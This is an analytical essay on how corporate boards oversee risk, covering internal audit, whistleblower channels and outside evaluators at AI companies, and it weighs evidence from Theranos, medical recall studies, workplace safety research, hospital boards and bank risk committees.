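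Audit is standard at listed companies, but seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero for involving it in safety, according to Stelling and colleagues. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out how it might work there. Auditors could examine three things:

- the model itself, including whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether its safeguards hold up;
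- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the security that prevents theft;
- the way people make decisions, including who can approve a release and how a concern gets to the board.

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, slow down releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay useful for longer. They would also have addressed a question that troubled OpenAI's directors in 2023, which was whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. An auditor could have checked the company's rules and the legal department's advice without judging the model.

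The proposal has weaknesses that Gomez and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss several launches. Giving auditors access to the most sensitive technical information raises the risk of leaks. Auditors may also not understand what they see, a problem that *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* raises too. Gomez and colleagues suggest a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. They do not test whether audits change what boards do.

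European rules have started to push companies in this direction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages the most serious risks and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose the assessor. If it picks the managers who run the safety program, the directors will get another report from the people they are supposed to check.

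### Whistleblower channels

Whistleblower channels let employees bypass the chain of managers, but they work only if someone outside that chain reads the messages. Purdue Pharma had a hotline, but according to Massachusetts, the company passed none of the tips on to the authorities.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. Developers must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, and update the person who made each report every month, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

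If an AI company releases a major model every 110 days and tells directors about warnings every 90 days, an employee's concern could easily reach the board after customers have the model. Boards could ask to receive urgent reports immediately, since the law sets only a minimum.

Many of the people who test AI models are contractors. California's general whistleblower law does not cover them, and it protects only reports of lawbreaking, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 also protects warnings about catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, but it too refers to employees. A contractor who finds a serious flaw in a model may therefore have less protection than an employee who learns of it from the contractor's report.

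### Outside evaluators and directors' own staff

Outside evaluators have less to fear from the chief executive than employees do, though they may want to be hired again. AI companies already use them more than companies in most industries would. METR tests models for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research looks for deception, and Irregular assesses hacking skills. But in late 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders checked how companies make decisions or whether they follow their own safety policies. Models that staff were using before release also got little outside scrutiny. This gap was serious because OpenAI's trouble in the summer of 2026 came from unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI decided to let four organizations work inside the company, which may narrow the gap.

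An evaluator helps the board only if the findings reach the directors unedited. Merck's trial-safety monitors saw the raw results, and a board could get something similar by hiring the evaluator directly. The contract would require the evaluator to send the full report to directors and management at the same time. Management could add comments but not remove anything.

Directors with other full-time jobs can't do much with a report with several hundred pages of test results a week before a launch. A few analysts who worked only for the board could read it, talk to the engineers and tell the directors which questions to ask. They would also give an uneasy employee someone to approach informally. The main danger is that executives would treat the analysts as spies and share less with them. Adams and Ferreira described the same problem between chief executives and boards. A written right to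 see documents and interview staff would help. OpenAI's nonprofit parent already has such a right, though critics found no public sign in September 2026 that it had the staff to use it.

Directors who insist on raw data can usually get it, as Richard Sackler did with Purdue's sales figures. His family owned the company, which made him hard to refuse, but any board has the legal power to demand equally detailed safety data.

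## Whether expert or independent directors make a difference

The usual argument for putting experts on a board is that directors can demand detailed safety data only if they know what to ask for. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, had very few experts on its board. Fortune (2015) reported that the company was worth $9 billion on paper because its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, said it had a device that could run many tests on a few drops of blood.

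### The famous directors of Theranos

George Shultz, a former secretary of state, joined the board of Theranos in 2011 after a meeting with its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that was planned for ten minutes and lasted two and a half hours. Nearly all the other outside directors joined through him, according to Fortune (2014). They included Henry Kissinger, two former senators, a retired admiral and a retired general. Of the 12 directors, seven had military or legislative backgrounds and two had medical ones, according to Directors & Boards' *What's in a Name?*. The two with medical backgrounds were a transplant surgeon and a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. James Mattis, the retired general, recalled asking Holmes why she wanted him, since he was "not a medical person".

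Theranos was running many of its tests on ordinary machines. Shultz and the admiral, Gary Roughead, testified that they had believed it was using its own technology for all of them, according to Axios' *Court documents show lack of response from Theranos board* (2017). "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me," Shultz said, Bloomberg (2017) reported. Roughead said he did not have the information to tell whether the allegations were true, according to MedCity News, but that is a poor excuse because directors have the legal power to get such information.

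Theranos's directors did not need scientific training to ask how many of the company's tests ran on its own device. A laboratory expert would probably have gone further and asked the company to split each patient's blood sample, send half to a conventional laboratory and compare the results. The directors could have hired such an expert for a few weeks.

In October 2015, after press reports had questioned its technology, Theranos cut its board to five people: Holmes, her deputy, a construction executive, Mattis and the company's outside lawyer. Critics had complained that the board lacked medical knowledge, yet both of its physicians moved to an advisory body. Fortune (2015) reported that the board said it stood "wholeheartedly behind the management". As of March 2017, Theranos had not commissioned an outside investigation. It eventually voided or corrected close to a million test results,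 after journalists and federal inspectors had exposed the problem.

More scientists on its board might have helped Theranos, but Clovis's directors included a leading cancer researcher and still signed documents that gave the wrong response rate. Studies of many companies are better evidence than either case.

### Women directors and medical recalls

Few researchers have measured how directors affect dangerous products. The closest study is *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021). It covers 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by 92 listed companies that made FDA-regulated products, including drugs and medical devices, using data on how many women sat on each company's board.

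Companies with at least two women directors recalled life-threatening products 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. Roddel, in *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*, reports this as a 35% reduction, which implies a wait of about 52 days instead of 80. Having only one woman on the board made no difference to the speed of these recalls, but having a third woman shortened the wait further.

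Companies with even one woman on the board also announced 120% more recalls for minor defects, such as misprinted labels. Executives had privately told the researchers that they could choose not to recall these products because the defects were easy to hide from regulators (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020, *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*).

Careful companies might simply appoint more women, so Wowak and colleagues also followed each company over time. When the proportion of women on a board rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), severe recalls came 16 days sooner and minor recalls rose by 30%, or about three more per company over the whole period. This method accounts for permanent differences between companies but not temporary ones. For example, a company reprimanded by the FDA may bring in new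 managers who both speed up recalls and recruit women. Several further checks, including one for reverse causation, make such explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

Post and colleagues do not know why recalls changed, but three possible explanations do not involve technical expertise. Women directors may be more cautious, they may be more inclined to follow rules, or men may take fewer risks when they expect new colleagues to object.

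A later study of workplace injuries suggests that the effect may not be specific to women. *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power* (Roddel, 2025) describes the study, in which Wowak and two colleagues used data on 266 companies from 2002 to 2011. They found fewer injuries where boards had more women, and also where boards had more directors from racial and ethnic minorities. Women had much more influence when they held powerful positions on important committees. One plausible reading is that boards benefit from people outside the usual social circle, provided they have some authority. Theranos, by contrast, had recruited most of its outside directors from one man's acquaintances.

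Evidence on pollution is similar. Hsu (2024), in *The Eco Gender Gap in Boardrooms*, found that companies with women directors did less environmental damage but had higher overhead costs. To separate the directors' effect from companies' choice of directors, Hsu also examined a California law that required women on boards. The results suggested that women directors caused at least part of the reduction in damage.

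### Independent directors and injured workers

Stock exchange rules adopted in 2003 let researchers test the effect of board independence as well. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used the rules to study workplace safety from 1996 to 2008. Their sample covered 377 companies, of which 88 had to change their boards, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. Those 88 controlled nearly 1,600 workplaces.

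Injury and illness rates at the affected companies' workplaces fell by 9% of the average rate, relative to companies that already had independent boards. The chance that a workplace would violate federal safety standards fell by 17%. Guo and Wang explain in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that the affected companies spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it.

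*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper, examined corporate governance reforms of the same period and reached the opposite conclusion. Injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards, and those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The paper suggests that outside directors may care more about short-term profits. The two studies also differ on the main reason for the change in injuries. Guo and Wang's published study deserves more weight than a conference abstract, but their 9% figure is far from settled.

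Studies from other countries mostly link independent directors to better safety. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* reports better safety at large Australian companies with more independent directors. A 2026 conference paper, *Re-Industrialization and the Organizational Production of Occupational Risk in Taiwan*, reports lower injury rates at listed Taiwanese companies with independent directors. Nothing like an experiment determined which companies had independent directors in either country.

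Guo and Wang found the improvement mainly in companies where long-term investors with a record of caring about employees owned an above-average share. Independent directors depend on shareholders for their seats, so they may reduce injuries mainly when shareholders want them to. Injuries are also relatively easy for outsiders to understand. A part-time director can ask why an injury rate has risen, but would have much more trouble spotting a flaw in flight-control software.

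### Does relevant experience help?

Comparing companies that have expert directors with companies that don't can be badly misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an expert director, 100 dangerous companies would have ten accidents a year each and 100 safe ones would have four. An expert would cut any company's accidents by 20%. Dangerous companies have more reason to appoint one, so 75 of them do, compared with 25 of the safe ones. Companies with an expert would then average 6.8 accidents a year and those without would average 5.5, even though every expert reduced accidents.

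| | Dangerous companies | Safe companies | Average accidents per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | 75, with 8 accidents each | 25, with 3.2 each | 6.8 |
| Without an expert | 25, with 10 accidents each | 75, with 4 each | 5.5 |

The companies with experts have 24% more accidents, even though every expert has made a company safer. The opposite bias can arise if experts who value their reputations refuse to join dangerous companies, which would make experts look useful even if they do nothing.

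Homroy and Slechten (2017), in *Do Board Expertise and Networked Boards Affect Environmental Performance?*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied 274 large British companies from 2006 to 2014 and found lower greenhouse gas emissions at those with a director experienced in environmental issues. To separate the directors' influence from companies' reasons for hiring them, they used the number of suitable candidates available, which makes a company more likely to appoint an expert but should not directly affect how much it pollutes. Emissions were still lower at companies with an expert, and the reduction was larger when the expert sat on a board committee for environmental issues. Companies with expert directors also spent more on equipment and research, so the experts may have persuaded them to invest in cleaner technology.

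Chen, De Silva and Slechten, in *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, judged American directors by the records of companies they had already overseen. Using federal data on toxic chemical releases from 2000 to 2017, they found that companies tended to appoint directors with clean records, and that companies with more such directors on their boards had lower releases from their factories.

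Clean companies might attract directors with clean records, so Chen and colleagues looked at companies with unchanged boards and stable past performance whose directors also sat on other boards. When those other companies had better environmental records, releases at the first company were lower too. This suggests that directors carry good practices from one company to another, but new regulations or technology could also have improved both companies at once.

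These results are the most encouraging evidence that expert directors help, but pollution is easier to manage than many product hazards. Companies already know how to measure it, and a director who has seen another factory cut its pollution can recommend the same equipment. Boeing's directors, by contrast, would have needed someone to find a danger that the company's own safety assessment had missed.

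### Hospital boards and their committees

Hospitals are one of the few settings where researchers can compare board committees with patient deaths. Jiang, Fraser and colleagues did so in *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*, using a 2006 survey of 562 hospital and health-system leaders. Mortality for six common conditions was 5.4% at hospitals whose boards had a committee on the quality of care and 6% at the others, a difference of about six deaths per thousand patients.

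*Board oversight of quality* reports that hospitals did even better when senior physicians took part in the committee's work. Hospitals also tended to do better when their boards put quality on the agenda of meetings, compared the hospital with national benchmarks, and considered patient safety when evaluating executives. Benchmarks matter because directors often misjudge their own hospital. At more than half of low-quality hospitals, directors thought their hospital was above average, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives*.

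The committees may not have caused the good care, because well-run hospitals are more likely to have one. *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of 122 papers, found that much of the research relied on surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show whether the committee or the good care came first.

### Banks before the financial crisis

Researchers have better data on banks than on any other industry. Banks report their finances to regulators every quarter, their share prices respond quickly to bad news, and the 2008 crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk.

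Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. In a 2010 version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed banks, the score depended on several facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
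- whether directors on the committee overseeing risk had banking experience;
- how often that committee met.

Pay served as a rough measure of power, since a bank is unlikely to ignore an executive who earns nearly as much as the chief executive. Banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and had fewer bad loans during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores were also less exposed to very large losses, known as tail risk.

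Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had chosen compliant experts to approve their plans.

Both findings make sense if expertise helps people pursue whatever goal they already have. A chief risk officer's job is to prevent large losses, while a director's is usually to serve the shareholders, who can gain from gambles that are bad for everyone else. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets, owes its depositors $95, and can choose either a safe strategy or a risky one with an even chance of success.

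| Strategy | Assets a year later | Left for shareholders | Shortfall for depositors or their insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $102 | $7 | $0 |
| Risky, and it succeeds | $115 | $20 | $0 |
| Risky, and it fails | $85 | $0 | $10 |

The risky strategy leaves the bank with $100 on average, $2 less than the safe one. But shareholders get an average of $10 from it instead of $7, because someone else bears the worst of the losses. A director with no financial training might reject the gamble out of nervousness, while an expert could work out that it is better for shareholders.

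Minton and colleagues (2011) offered this as one explanation in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*. Another was that experts were more comfortable with complicated investments. In that earlier version of the study, boards with more independent directors took less risk, so independence and expertise seemed to have opposite effects on risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli's score also gave banks credit for directors with banking experience, so the division between cautious officers and bold directors is not a clean one. But the board had put those directors on the risk committee, which gave them a reason to use their knowledge cautiously. At a company with a dangerous product, the same knowledge could lead a director to be cautious or to take risks. An expert in drug development can spot a weak trial, but can also see better than a non-expert how valuable the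 drug would be if it reached the market first.

### Ordering companies to be careful

After the crisis, Congress tried to make all large banks adopt the arrangements that had seemed to work. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 banks to test the result in two ways. They compared banks that had to make changes with banks that had already complied, and they compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk. One of the tests gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it, perhaps because banks felt safe enough to take more risk. Risk did fall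 after the law passed, but other parts of the law may have been the cause.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law forced to set up a risk committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, particularly when its members knew more about risk. In interviews, the researchers found committees that actively questioned management, but tasks required by regulators left them less time to do so.

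One explanation is that cautious banks take fewer risks and also prefer to have committees, so the committees themselves do little. Ellul and Yerramilli used several statistical methods to allow for this possibility. Another explanation is that a committee helps only if the directors want it to. A bank can obey the law by giving three directors a new title and having them meet quarterly. The evidence fits both explanations, and under either one, a company that copies a careful competitor's committee shouldn't expect the same results. Boeing's board created its safety committee only after two crashes, and the committee did not prevent the door plug accident.

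Making executives legally accountable may work better than adding a committee. In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who are not directors owe shareholders the same duties as directors do. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou (2021), in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar ones owned by companies incorporated elsewhere. In the two years after the ruling, injuries at the Delaware companies' workplaces fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others.

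The fall was larger at companies that already had a risk management system, and at those where executives responsible for risk were paid more relative to the chief executive. It was smaller at companies short of money. These differences support the idea that the ruling caused the improvement, because companies changed most where executives had the most power to act. The ruling came during a deep recession, which could also have affected the results, but the researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups' profits or employment had changed.

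### What the measurements miss

All these studies need something to count, and recalls are particularly hard to interpret. A company may recall many products because it makes bad ones or because it looks hard for defects. A researcher counting listeria recalls would have found none at Blue Bell in 2013 and 2014, although the company's own tests kept finding the bacteria. The time between discovering a severe defect and recalling the product is a better measure, so Wowak and colleagues' 28-day result is more convincing than their 120% result.

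Injury figures have a similar weakness because employers report them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) warns that tying executives' pay to safety can encourage managers to hide accidents. Guo and Wang found that companies with newly independent boards tied pay to safety more often, so some of the 9% fall could reflect missing reports. The drop in safety violations is reassuring, because managers have less control over what a government inspector finds.

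Companies choose their own directors, and researchers cannot avoid this problem by assigning directors at random. Only one of the 80 studies of senior leaders and workplace safety in the Lloyd's Register Foundation review was a randomized trial. In that trial, owners and senior leaders of small businesses received training in safety leadership. Their written policies improved, but a year later their employees had not noticed better leadership or a safer atmosphere.

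A board might also reduce workplace injuries without making its products safer. Before the MAX crashes, the safety information Boeing's directors received was often about accidents to factory workers. Such injuries are common enough to compare every year, but a fatal design flaw may appear once in decades, so even a very good study of injuries doesn't show whether the same directors would have caught such a flaw.

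This problem is worse for AI. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so researchers can't compare hundreds of boards as they have compared hundreds of factory owners, and the most serious accidents may not have happened yet. The bank studies may still be relevant to OpenAI, where the committee that can halt a release is chaired by one AI safety researcher, Zico Kolter, and was joined by another, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. But unlike bank directors, they serve a nonprofit whose legal duty is to its mission, so they have less reason to use their expertise to justify a profitable gamble.
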